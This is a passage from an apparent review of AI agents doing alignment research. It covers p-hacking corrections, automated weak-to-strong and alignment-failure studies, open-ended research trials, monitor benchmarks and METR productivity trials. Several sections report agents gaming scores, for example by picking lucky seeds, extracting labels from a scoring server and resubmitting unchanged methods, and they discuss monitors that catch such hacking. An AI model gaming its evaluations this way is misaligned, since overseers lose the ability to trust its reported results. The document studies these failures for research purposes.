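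The prompt encouraged this, so a neutral request would probably lead to fewer false findings. But an agent can produce extra false findings without looking for significance on purpose. If it looks at the data before choosing an analysis, the same data influence both the choice and the test. Suppose an agent reports a particular analysis with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports something else. If there is no real effect, it reports that analysis half the time, and 9.75% of those reports have a p-value below 0.05, almost twice the expected 5%.

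Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by running the agent again, which is something nobody can do with a human analyst's first look at the data. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with p-value *p*.
2. A program draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's finished code on each. This is cheap. It then sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most *p*, and the rest.
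3. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses some subsamples from each group without seeing the earlier work.
4. Each copy states its statistical model and the hypothesis it tested, and only then compares them with the original agent's. If they match, it has chosen the same analysis again.

If *F* is the share of copies that choose the same analysis on favourable subsamples, and *U* the share on the others, then

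corrected *p* = *pF* / (*pF* + (1 − *p*)*U*)

When *F* equals *U*, the agent's choice didn't depend on how good the result looked, and the p-value stays the same. Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.03, and its copies choose the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples (*F*) and 20% of the others (*U*). The corrected p-value is 0.018 / 0.212, or about 0.085, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

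Among cases where the agent reports a given analysis and there is no real effect, the corrected p-value is guaranteed to fall below 5% at most 5% of the time as the dataset and the number of reruns grow. The corrected test can still detect a real effect if there are enough data. In the simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to near 5%.

All of this assumes that the sampling units are independent and that the p-value is valid for an analysis fixed in advance. The agent must also choose the reported analysis reasonably often, which is doubtful when it has been asked to find something interesting, and its habits must be similar on small and large samples. Gunsilius and colleagues call the hardest assumption for this section "trust your agent", meaning that the code does what the agent claims and the agent describes it truthfully. Luu's video and the bayesm extensions are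 reasons to doubt both, so a team can apply the correction only after the five checks. The correction also doesn't cover a researcher who looks at the first result and asks the agent to try again without the short answers, which is how a small team normally works.

The method doesn't suit the invented sweep in any case. In their main tests, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agent at least 240 more times for each result, on subsamples a tenth the size of the data. With five training runs, a subsample that size would be less than one run. The method would fit better where a team has thousands of independent units, such as conversations with different users.

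In the same study, agents often corrected their own p-values for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because the data had influenced which tests they corrected for. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search on one real dataset, yet it still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Telling an agent not to hunt for significant results is therefore a weak safeguard.

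### What to fix in advance

Gunsilius and colleagues accept that specifying the whole analysis beforehand would remove the problem, but they reject it because it takes away the flexibility that makes agents useful. They have economists in mind, who often get one dataset and can't collect another. The alignment team can train more models, so it loses much less by committing itself. Before the sweep starts, it could save a dated file with these decisions:

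- Main comparison: the average rate of unwanted answers across the three models after fine-tuning on code with security holes, against the same models before. This is a single test at 5%.
- Unit of analysis: the training run, not the answer.
- Scoring: the rule, its cut-off and the list of test questions.
- Exclusions: only runs that crashed, identified from the log before anyone has seen their scores.
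- The 12 separate comparisons: report all of them, with a threshold of 0.42%.
- Record: every analysis the agent runs, including the ones it doesn't report.

The agent can try different analyses on the pilot data before the team writes this file. It can also explore the full results afterwards, as long as the team treats its findings as suggestions. To test a suggestion, the team trains the same condition with five new seeds and reruns exactly the same analysis. This costs $6.25 in the cheap sweep and $300 in the expensive one. If the effect was a fluke of training, it has only a 5% chance of being significant again. New seeds can't expose a flaw in the scoring rule or the test questions, because those stay the same.

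### Human code has bugs too

It is partly fair to object that all of this holds agents to a standard that human researchers rarely meet. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published R scripts, of which 74% failed on their first run in a clean environment and 56% still failed after automated repairs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar failure rate for agents, whose code failed 58% of the time on UnivEarth, a set of questions about observations of the Earth.

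The two figures can't be compared. The R scripts had presumably worked on their authors' computers and often failed on others because something was missing. The agents were attempting new problems, probably with models that are now out of date. Both figures leave out code that runs but gives a wrong result.

Agents may write better research code than people do on average, because they can quickly write the tests and documentation that small research groups often skip. In the reproduction study by Nadgir and colleagues, people were about as accurate with an agent as without one, but the task had a known result that reveals most mistakes.

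Liu's concern would remain even if the error rates were equal. Researchers who delegate the code become its reviewers, with only a superficial grasp of how it behaves in unusual cases, and Liu worries most about those with little training in software. Somebody who wrote a bad script knows which parts were guesses and may remember them when a result looks odd. Liu has no data on this, but in Shen and Tamkin's trial the people who used an assistant fell furthest behind on debugging questions. As a quick test, the person who will sign the paper can predict what the table will show, and explain why, before the planted answers go through the scripts. If they can't, they don't yet understand the code well enough to defend the result.

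A randomised experiment could settle the comparison. All the researchers would get the same specifications for new experiments, and data in which the organisers had hidden an effect of known size. Half of them would work with agents. Everyone would have the same total time, so the group with agents could spend the hours it saved on checking. Reviewers who didn't know which projects had used agents would count only the errors that the researchers had missed and that changed a conclusion, because counting every bug would reward tidy code over correct results.

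If 20% of the projects in one group and 10% in the other contained an error of this kind, such an experiment would need about 200 projects per group to detect the difference reliably. Nadgir and colleagues had 25 sessions in each group. The agents would probably be out of date by the time anyone had finished 400 projects.

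## Letting agents run the whole research loop

So far the invented team has set the question and the scoring rule and made the final judgement, and agents have done much of the work in between. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes an experiment, runs it, analyses the result and decides what to try next, with little human direction. In two studies that Anthropic published in 2026, such agents beat the human baseline. A group led from Princeton gave one of the models from those studies open-ended questions, and it did badly. The biggest difference between the tasks is that in Anthropic's studies a program could score every attempt.

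### Weak teachers and strong students

The April study concerns weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train models more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Researchers simulate this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, including its mistakes. They then measure how much of its ability the strong model shows despite the wrong labels.

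The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let *w* be the weak teacher's performance, *c* the performance the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels, and *s* its performance after training with only the weak teacher's help. Then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5 and one that only matches the teacher scores 0.

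In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both open Qwen models. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The models were small enough that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel, each in its own sandbox with code for training models and for the known methods. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, save their code in shared storage, and send predictions to a scoring server that returned the PGR. The correct labels were on the server, not in the sandboxes. Wen and colleagues kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so no agent could delete them by accident.

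For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in model calls and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

This comparison is biased in the agents' favor. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that happened to suit the test questions. Tests of the methods in other settings are better evidence.

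Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. Another method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes a method that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at that scale.

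The methods were mostly easy to understand. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The method that went to production estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, and trained the student on corrected labels.

Wen and colleagues also learned how to direct such a group. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also hurt, because the agents rushed into full training runs when a cheap test of the idea would have been enough. (This last lesson comes from development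 runs and not from a full-scale comparison.)

Some agents gamed the score by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, picking lucky random seeds, or using the scoring server's replies to work out correct labels. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other ways. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for the whole project. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The researchers also optimised only on the chat task, because on maths and code the agents found ways to succeed without the weak teacher.

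### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave agents the more practical job of reducing ten known faults in open models of two to seven billion parameters through further training. The faults included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

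Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. Shares of 0.5 on three benchmarks give a mean of 0.5, but shares of 0.9 on two and zero on the third give a mean of zero, so an agent can't ignore a benchmark that is hard to improve.

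Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours:

1. Before they started, four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared file of known methods.
2. Each of the five read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor rejected code that didn't match its paper.
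4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, checked that it hadn't lost general ability, and posted the result for all five agents.
6. The agent began a new session, with a file that listed what it had already tried.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up under Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour in another. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

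The check on general ability was weak because it used only a few hundred questions per test. It could catch a collapse but would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points. A model can look safer partly because it has become less useful. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, which a user might well notice.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

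They don't treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the human researchers had one attempt and couldn't see their scores or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and saw a score after each. The best of 150 noisy scores is also too high on average. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. Researchers at large laboratories might also have had more time and stronger reasons to find a good idea.

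For deception, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on whether one compares averages or best results. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea, which came from one person working without feedback.

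Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of work in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They ran the agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents don't need to be given ideas for problems of this kind, but the literature already contained good ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can refine known methods than that they can find new ones.

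In another experiment, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Only Anthropic could run this experiment, since nobody else has the early version.

Chen and colleagues had a monitor read all 1,601 attempts afterwards and excluded the 39 (2.4%) that it flagged as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the study reports came from the 39 attempts. A web version of the study has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title fits the evidence better because it includes "well-characterized" and omits "reliably".

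### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on questions that no program could score. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote each paper, and had worked on its question for months, reviewed what the agent produced.

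One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model has changed in character. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU credits, its own computer and web access. It could also ask other AI systems for reviews.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

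Reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, saw weak results and dropped them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then wrote careful papers about negative results.

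The agents had been told to consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

These papers would not have fooled an expert. They reported failures honestly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. One minor finding, which the reviewers thought might be interesting, bears on the invented team's topic. Fine-tuning a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave broadly. A small team could use an agent like this to collect early leads, but it shouldn't rely on the agent's conclusion that an idea has failed.

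The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the harness had caused the failure. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and also failed, though it found a realistic dataset. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some.

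Opus 4.8 thus succeeded in Chen and colleagues' study but not here. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste. That seems plausible when a score identifies the good experiments. Without a score, the agents here ran hundreds of experiments and still couldn't determine which line of work to pursue.

### Where human direction helps

Chen and colleagues found that human ideas made no difference, but in their study people had already chosen the benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the earlier step of deciding what to measure. The group, from Meta, had the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model build benchmarks for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds. In each round, other agents attempted the tasks, and a judge checked whether the tasks were valid and solvable. A good benchmark also had to be hard.

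The group varied how much direction a person gave at the start. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, which did not help build the benchmarks, scored on the best version from each run. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Direction from a person | Subject of the benchmark | Score of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging replies to peer reviews | 83.1 |
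| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Judging replies to peer reviews | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

Detailed direction helped more than a single sentence on both subjects, and much more on one. Each benchmark had only ten tasks and each setting had one run, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The detailed version also came with better source material, so the effects of the material and the instructions can't be separated.

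People also helped when the agent got stuck. On a third benchmark, about repairing training code that runs but gives poor results, the agent made little progress for five rounds. The group then split the run into two copies, and in one of them a person gave the agent three practical instructions, such as making the tasks last several hours and building them from complete files. Muse Spark's own score on the benchmark fell to 64 in that copy, compared with 88 in the copy without help.

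A small team's agents need a full specification, including what would count as a convincing test. One sentence such as "investigate emergent misalignment in small models" is probably not much better than no direction. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study abandoned their best ideas within ten hours, so someone should look at the rejected ideas on the first day. Nobody has tested whether a person could have saved the agents' papers this way, but it would take about an hour.

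*Aligning Autoresearch* also tested whether a model can catch agents that cheat. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, all containing reward hacking. The hacking occurred naturally in 41 of them, and the researchers had a model insert it into honest transcripts to make the other 128. The typical transcript has 264 commands, one of which is a hack, and the model being tested must identify it.

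The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacked commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was about 65 out of 100. Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues used as their monitor, found 55%. Their task was different, since the monitor mainly had to decide whether an attempt contained any cheating, and it read long transcripts in stages. Still, the 39 cases it found are probably an undercount.

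HackBench leaves out honest transcripts, so it can't show how often a monitor would accuse an innocent agent. It does report that in early trials, agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly forbade it, so a small team should include that instruction even if it also uses a monitor.

### Errors that pass review

Monitors look for agents that break the rules, but an agent can also follow the rules and make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI does the research that shows whether the next is safe. It argues that unnoticed mistakes in this research could give people false confidence, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

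The argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success (such as whether a proof is valid), and fuzzy tasks, which do not. People may still judge a fuzzy task well, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The dangerous tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

Safety research has at least two such tasks. One is judging how much researchers can infer about a model's real behaviour from substitutes, such as honesty tests. They use substitutes because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. The other task is combining many results whose errors are related.

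Related errors can greatly increase the chance that every experiment misleads. Suppose ten experiments suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all mislead when it is, the chance is at least 5%. Running another hundred experiments that depend on the same assumption would not bring that chance below 5%.

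Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and agents produce so much work that reviewers hurry. Eventually, agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

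In many fields, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on this is too risky for very powerful AI, because the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model. One possible remedy they see is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. Another is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. They consider both unsolved, because it is hard to verify that the skill carried over, and because somebody must still combine the smaller judgements, whose errors are related.

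The hypothetical team would face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose its agents finish 40 experiments in a month, four of which have a serious error, and the three people can check only five. If they choose at random, they have a 43% chance of picking at least one flawed experiment. Even if they spot every error in what they check, an average of 3.5 flawed experiments remain. The team would do better to check the results it wants to publish or build on, and to treat the rest as leads.

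Reading answers, planting known effects and recomputing numbers can show that the scoring rule works as intended, but these checks can't settle the harder question of whether the rule captures what people mean by misalignment. If the rule misses an important kind of bad answer, the results of all 60 runs will agree and still be wrong. A critic outside the team would probably help, especially one who thinks the rule is too narrow.

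Some of the argument applies less to a small team, which usually isn't deciding whether to release a powerful model. Others can also repeat the team's experiments and correct it later. The argument is mostly reasoning, supported by examples of models misreporting their work, but there is no measurement of whether reviewers miss errors more often when agents do the research. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the errors were easy to see.

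However, the reviewers there had spent months on the same question. A small team will be tempted to give agents questions that it has no time to study, and then it will lack that advantage. So a small team has a practical reason to run the whole loop only on topics where at least one member could have written the paper.

### What a small team could copy

Both of Anthropic's systems are public, including the code for the agents, so a team can copy the loop. But the loop is useful only for problems with an automatic score that takes few resources to compute, because the agents use the score to decide whether an attempt worked and what to try next. Without a score, agents can still survey the literature, describe each method before running it and share their findings.

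The invented team's original question, whether small open models develop emergent misalignment, is a poor fit for an agent-run loop, because an agent that tries to raise or lower the rate of unwanted answers isn't measuring how often the problem occurs. A follow-up question fits well: which change to the training prevents the unwanted answers without making the model worse at other things? The score could be the share of the rise in unwanted answers that a method removes. The agents would get three of the four datasets, and the fourth would stay hidden until the end, along with some of the test questions.

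The score must also be precise enough. In the sweep, fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of unwanted answers from 1% to 6%, and each run produced 400 answers. Suppose the agents try 150 methods, none of which has any effect. By chance in the sampled answers alone, the best one would probably appear to remove more than half of the rise. With 4,000 answers per run, it would still appear to remove about a fifth. The team should therefore collect more answers than it did for the sweep and retrain the winning method with new seeds before trusting the result.

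The costs of the published studies give a sense of scale:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, one fault | Kirgis and colleagues, one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Time | 5 days | Up to 48 hours | 6 days |
| Cost of model calls | Part of the $18,000 total | About $960 | Roughly $1,000 to $1,200 of $3,000 |
| Cost of GPUs | Part of the $18,000 total | About $600 | Not given |
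| Judge of success | Scoring server | Benchmarks and a separate scoring program | Authors of the original paper |

These cost figures are estimates. Chen and colleagues report about $4 an hour in model calls for each agent, or about $960 for 240 agent-hours. The $600 for GPUs assumes that each agent holds one GPU the whole time at $2.50 an hour, the price used for the sweep, though an H200 may cost more. The monitors and the models that grade answers may add to the bill.

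At the same rates, two agents working for one day would cost about $312 and could try about 30 methods. This is a sensible first test if a person reads the winning code and a sample of the resulting model's answers. People have to prepare the scoring before the test starts. Chen and colleagues looked at about 25 questions and 25 answers for each benchmark before accepting it. At a minute per item, doing this for four benchmarks takes a little over three hours.

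The price depends heavily on each training run taking only half an hour. If each run needed eight GPUs for three hours, as in the expensive version of the sweep, 150 methods would cost $9,000 in GPU time alone. The team could search on the smallest model and repeat only the best two or three methods on the larger one, at $60 per run. Wen and colleagues' disappointing test on Sonnet 4 is a reason to budget for those repeat runs from the start.

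## Measuring how much the tools speed a team up

A team can see from its bills what an agent-run search cost, but it can't observe how the same month would have gone without agents. Estimates of how much the tools help people who write software range from a loss of time to a more than tenfold gain. Some of that spread comes from differences in people, tools and years. The rest comes from people using "speedup" to mean several quantities, which can differ widely even for one person on one day.

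### Speed gain and value gain

A speed gain is how many times faster someone does a given set of tasks with AI. A value gain is how many times more useful their whole output is. Suppose a member of the invented team spends half of each eight-hour day writing code and the other half reading models' answers. Agents make the coding four times as fast but don't help with the reading.

A team can calculate the speed gain from a day's work before the tools or from a day's work with them. If a person used to code for four hours and read for four, and the tools make coding four times faster, the old day's work now takes one hour of coding and four of reading. The gain is 8/5, or 1.6x. If the person still codes for four hours and reads for four, the new day's work would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of reading without the tools. The gain is then 20/8, or 2.5x.

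In general, if AI speeds up some tasks by a factor *g*, and those tasks take up a share *s* of the day, then

gain on the old tasks = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*g*)

gain on the new tasks = 1 − *s* + *s* × *g*

The first formula uses the share of the day spent coding before the tools, and the second uses the share with the tools in use. If coding originally took half of the day, the gain from the first formula can't exceed 2x, however fast the agents become, while the gain from the second has no upper limit.

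In a May note, METR (2026) argued that the value gain lies between the two. The gain on old tasks is too low because people can spend more of the day on whatever AI has sped up. The gain on new tasks is too high because it is measured against doing today's mix of tasks by hand, and nobody would have chosen that mix without AI. Where the value gain falls between them depends on how useful extra code is when reading doesn't keep up. In METR's illustrative formula, value is the square root of the product of the two outputs, so four times as much code with the same amount of reading gives the team member a value gain of 2x. The range widens as the tools improve. When AI cuts one of two tasks from five hours to one, METR's figures are 1.67x for old tasks, 2.24x for value and 3x for new tasks.

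Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove this ordering for a person who knows how much AI helps with each task and divides their time to get the most value. They also assume that doubling every output doubles the value. People often misjudge how much AI helps, so the order can reverse in practice. Cunningham (2025) recommends recording the time shares before and after the tools arrive, because the change shows how readily people swap one kind of work for another.

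### Work that is worth doing only because it is cheap

METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that a person does only because AI has made it easy. Cunningham and Whitfill give an example from one of them, who started building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Work that would have taken him months took minutes, which feels like an enormous gain. But he had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that the apps were never worth much to him.

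A few hours of work that AI greatly speeds up can dominate an estimate. In an example from METR, an academic spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI did nothing for the other 90% of the week, the gain on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, while the gain on old tasks is 1x. The value gain is also 1x if the website is worth only as much as the four hours of work it displaced.

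An alignment team can easily use agents to build dashboards and transcript viewers that add little value. Some of the work that agents make easier is valuable, though. Before agents, a team of three could rarely spare a second person to implement the same idea from scratch, even though doing so may overturn a paper's main result. A useful test is whether the outcome of the work would change what the team does next. A second implementation usually passes this test, unlike a better-looking version of an existing chart.

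### METR's two trials

The most careful evidence on speed comes from two randomised trials by METR. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, as Willison describes. METR randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a podcast interview, predictions made beforehand ranged from a 24% to a 40% speed-up, and the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

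METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Developers described and submitted each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it, and then recorded how long the task took. METR reports changes in time, which the last column of the table converts to speed gains.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed gain |
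|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

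The tools probably help the missing people and tasks most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than the measured one. The first trial had a milder form of this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he left important or daunting tasks out of the trial, as well as large open-ended ones, where AI might have helped more.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate how much the selection matters. Tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole second trial, and 12% less where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half the sample was missing and resembled the best cases in the data, which gave a time saving of about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. The calculation can't rule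 out much larger gains on the missing work, because the estimates include nothing like a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it.

The two trials are strong evidence that members of a small team can be wrong about whether the tools speed them up or slow them down. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the gain today, because the developers worked on existing projects, many of them mature, and the second trial began a year before the newest models came out. In *Vibe Coding*, an August review of the field, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code. Nobody has designed a study to test this, but if it's right, an alignment team that writes new scripts for each experiment should gain more than METR's developers did.

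### What people say about their own work

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. The median reported gain in value was smaller, between 1.4x and 2x across three questions. One question asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, would be needed to replace them. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3x for March 2025 and a predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

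A gap between speed and value is expected if people use AI partly for low-value work, and METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. The sizes of the reported gains are less trustworthy than the gap between them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who answer a long survey about AI may be unusually keen on it. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gain. In one of the seven cases, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR judged that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

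METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the first trial and so discount their impressions. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. Because this is the survey group most relevant to a small alignment team, its low answers are a reason to plan on the lower end of the 1.4x to 2x range.

### Transcripts from a safety organisation

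The closest evidence on a safety organisation is METR's analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, METR calculated a time savings factor by dividing the estimated time that AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI by the time spent on them with AI.

The study calculates the time a person spends with AI from their messages. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and adds up those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the person was working with several agents.

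To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, GPT-4o first shortens each transcript but keeps the code changes. GPT-5 then reads the shortened transcript, judges which requests succeeded, and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same result. Failed and abandoned work counts as zero time, as does work that exists only because of the agent, such as writing its instruction file.

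METR checked the judge against 34 time estimates by people. Four staff members gave estimates for 26 of their own transcripts, and a fifth gave eight from the finished code alone. The judge was typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimate. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but a judge that always doubled the true time would correlate perfectly with it. The judge's estimate was longer than the human one in most of the 34 cases.

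The factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x once METR allowed for day-to-day variation. The table gives the central estimate for each person. For the last column, I assumed an eight-hour day in which AI didn't speed up any of the other work.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average main agents at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days | Gain over an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
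| A | 11.6x | 2.32 | 11.3 | 26 | 11.6x |
| B | 6.3x | 1.52 | 4.1 | 19 | 3.7x |
| C | 5.1x | 1.40 | 3.9 | 18 | 3.0x |
| D | 3.9x | 1.17 | 2.0 | 11 | 1.7x |
| E | 3.3x | 1.19 | 3.0 | 20 | 1.9x |
| F | 3.2x | 1.26 | 3.2 | 20 | 1.9x |
| G | 2.1x | 1.05 | 1.3 | 11 | 1.2x |

The median speedup falls from 3.9x on the tasks done with Claude Code to 1.9x over the whole day. Staff member A used Claude Code for more than eight hours a day, so his figure doesn't fall. Taken literally, it means he did about 3,400 hours' worth of engineering, or 1.7 working years, in a month of roughly 290 hours. It is hard to believe that the work was worth that much.

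METR calls the factors a soft upper bound on the real gain. In the eight pieces of finished code that one staff member reviewed, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that person wouldn't have done without AI. If the same share of the work behind a 4x factor were worthless, the real gain would be about 2.1x. The judge also compares staff with a generic engineer, which can inflate the factor because people mostly work on what they already do well. And it reads each transcript separately, so it may count time saved in a session whose result the person later threw away. When METR asked several staff members to estimate their own daily factor, every answer was below the study's central estimate.

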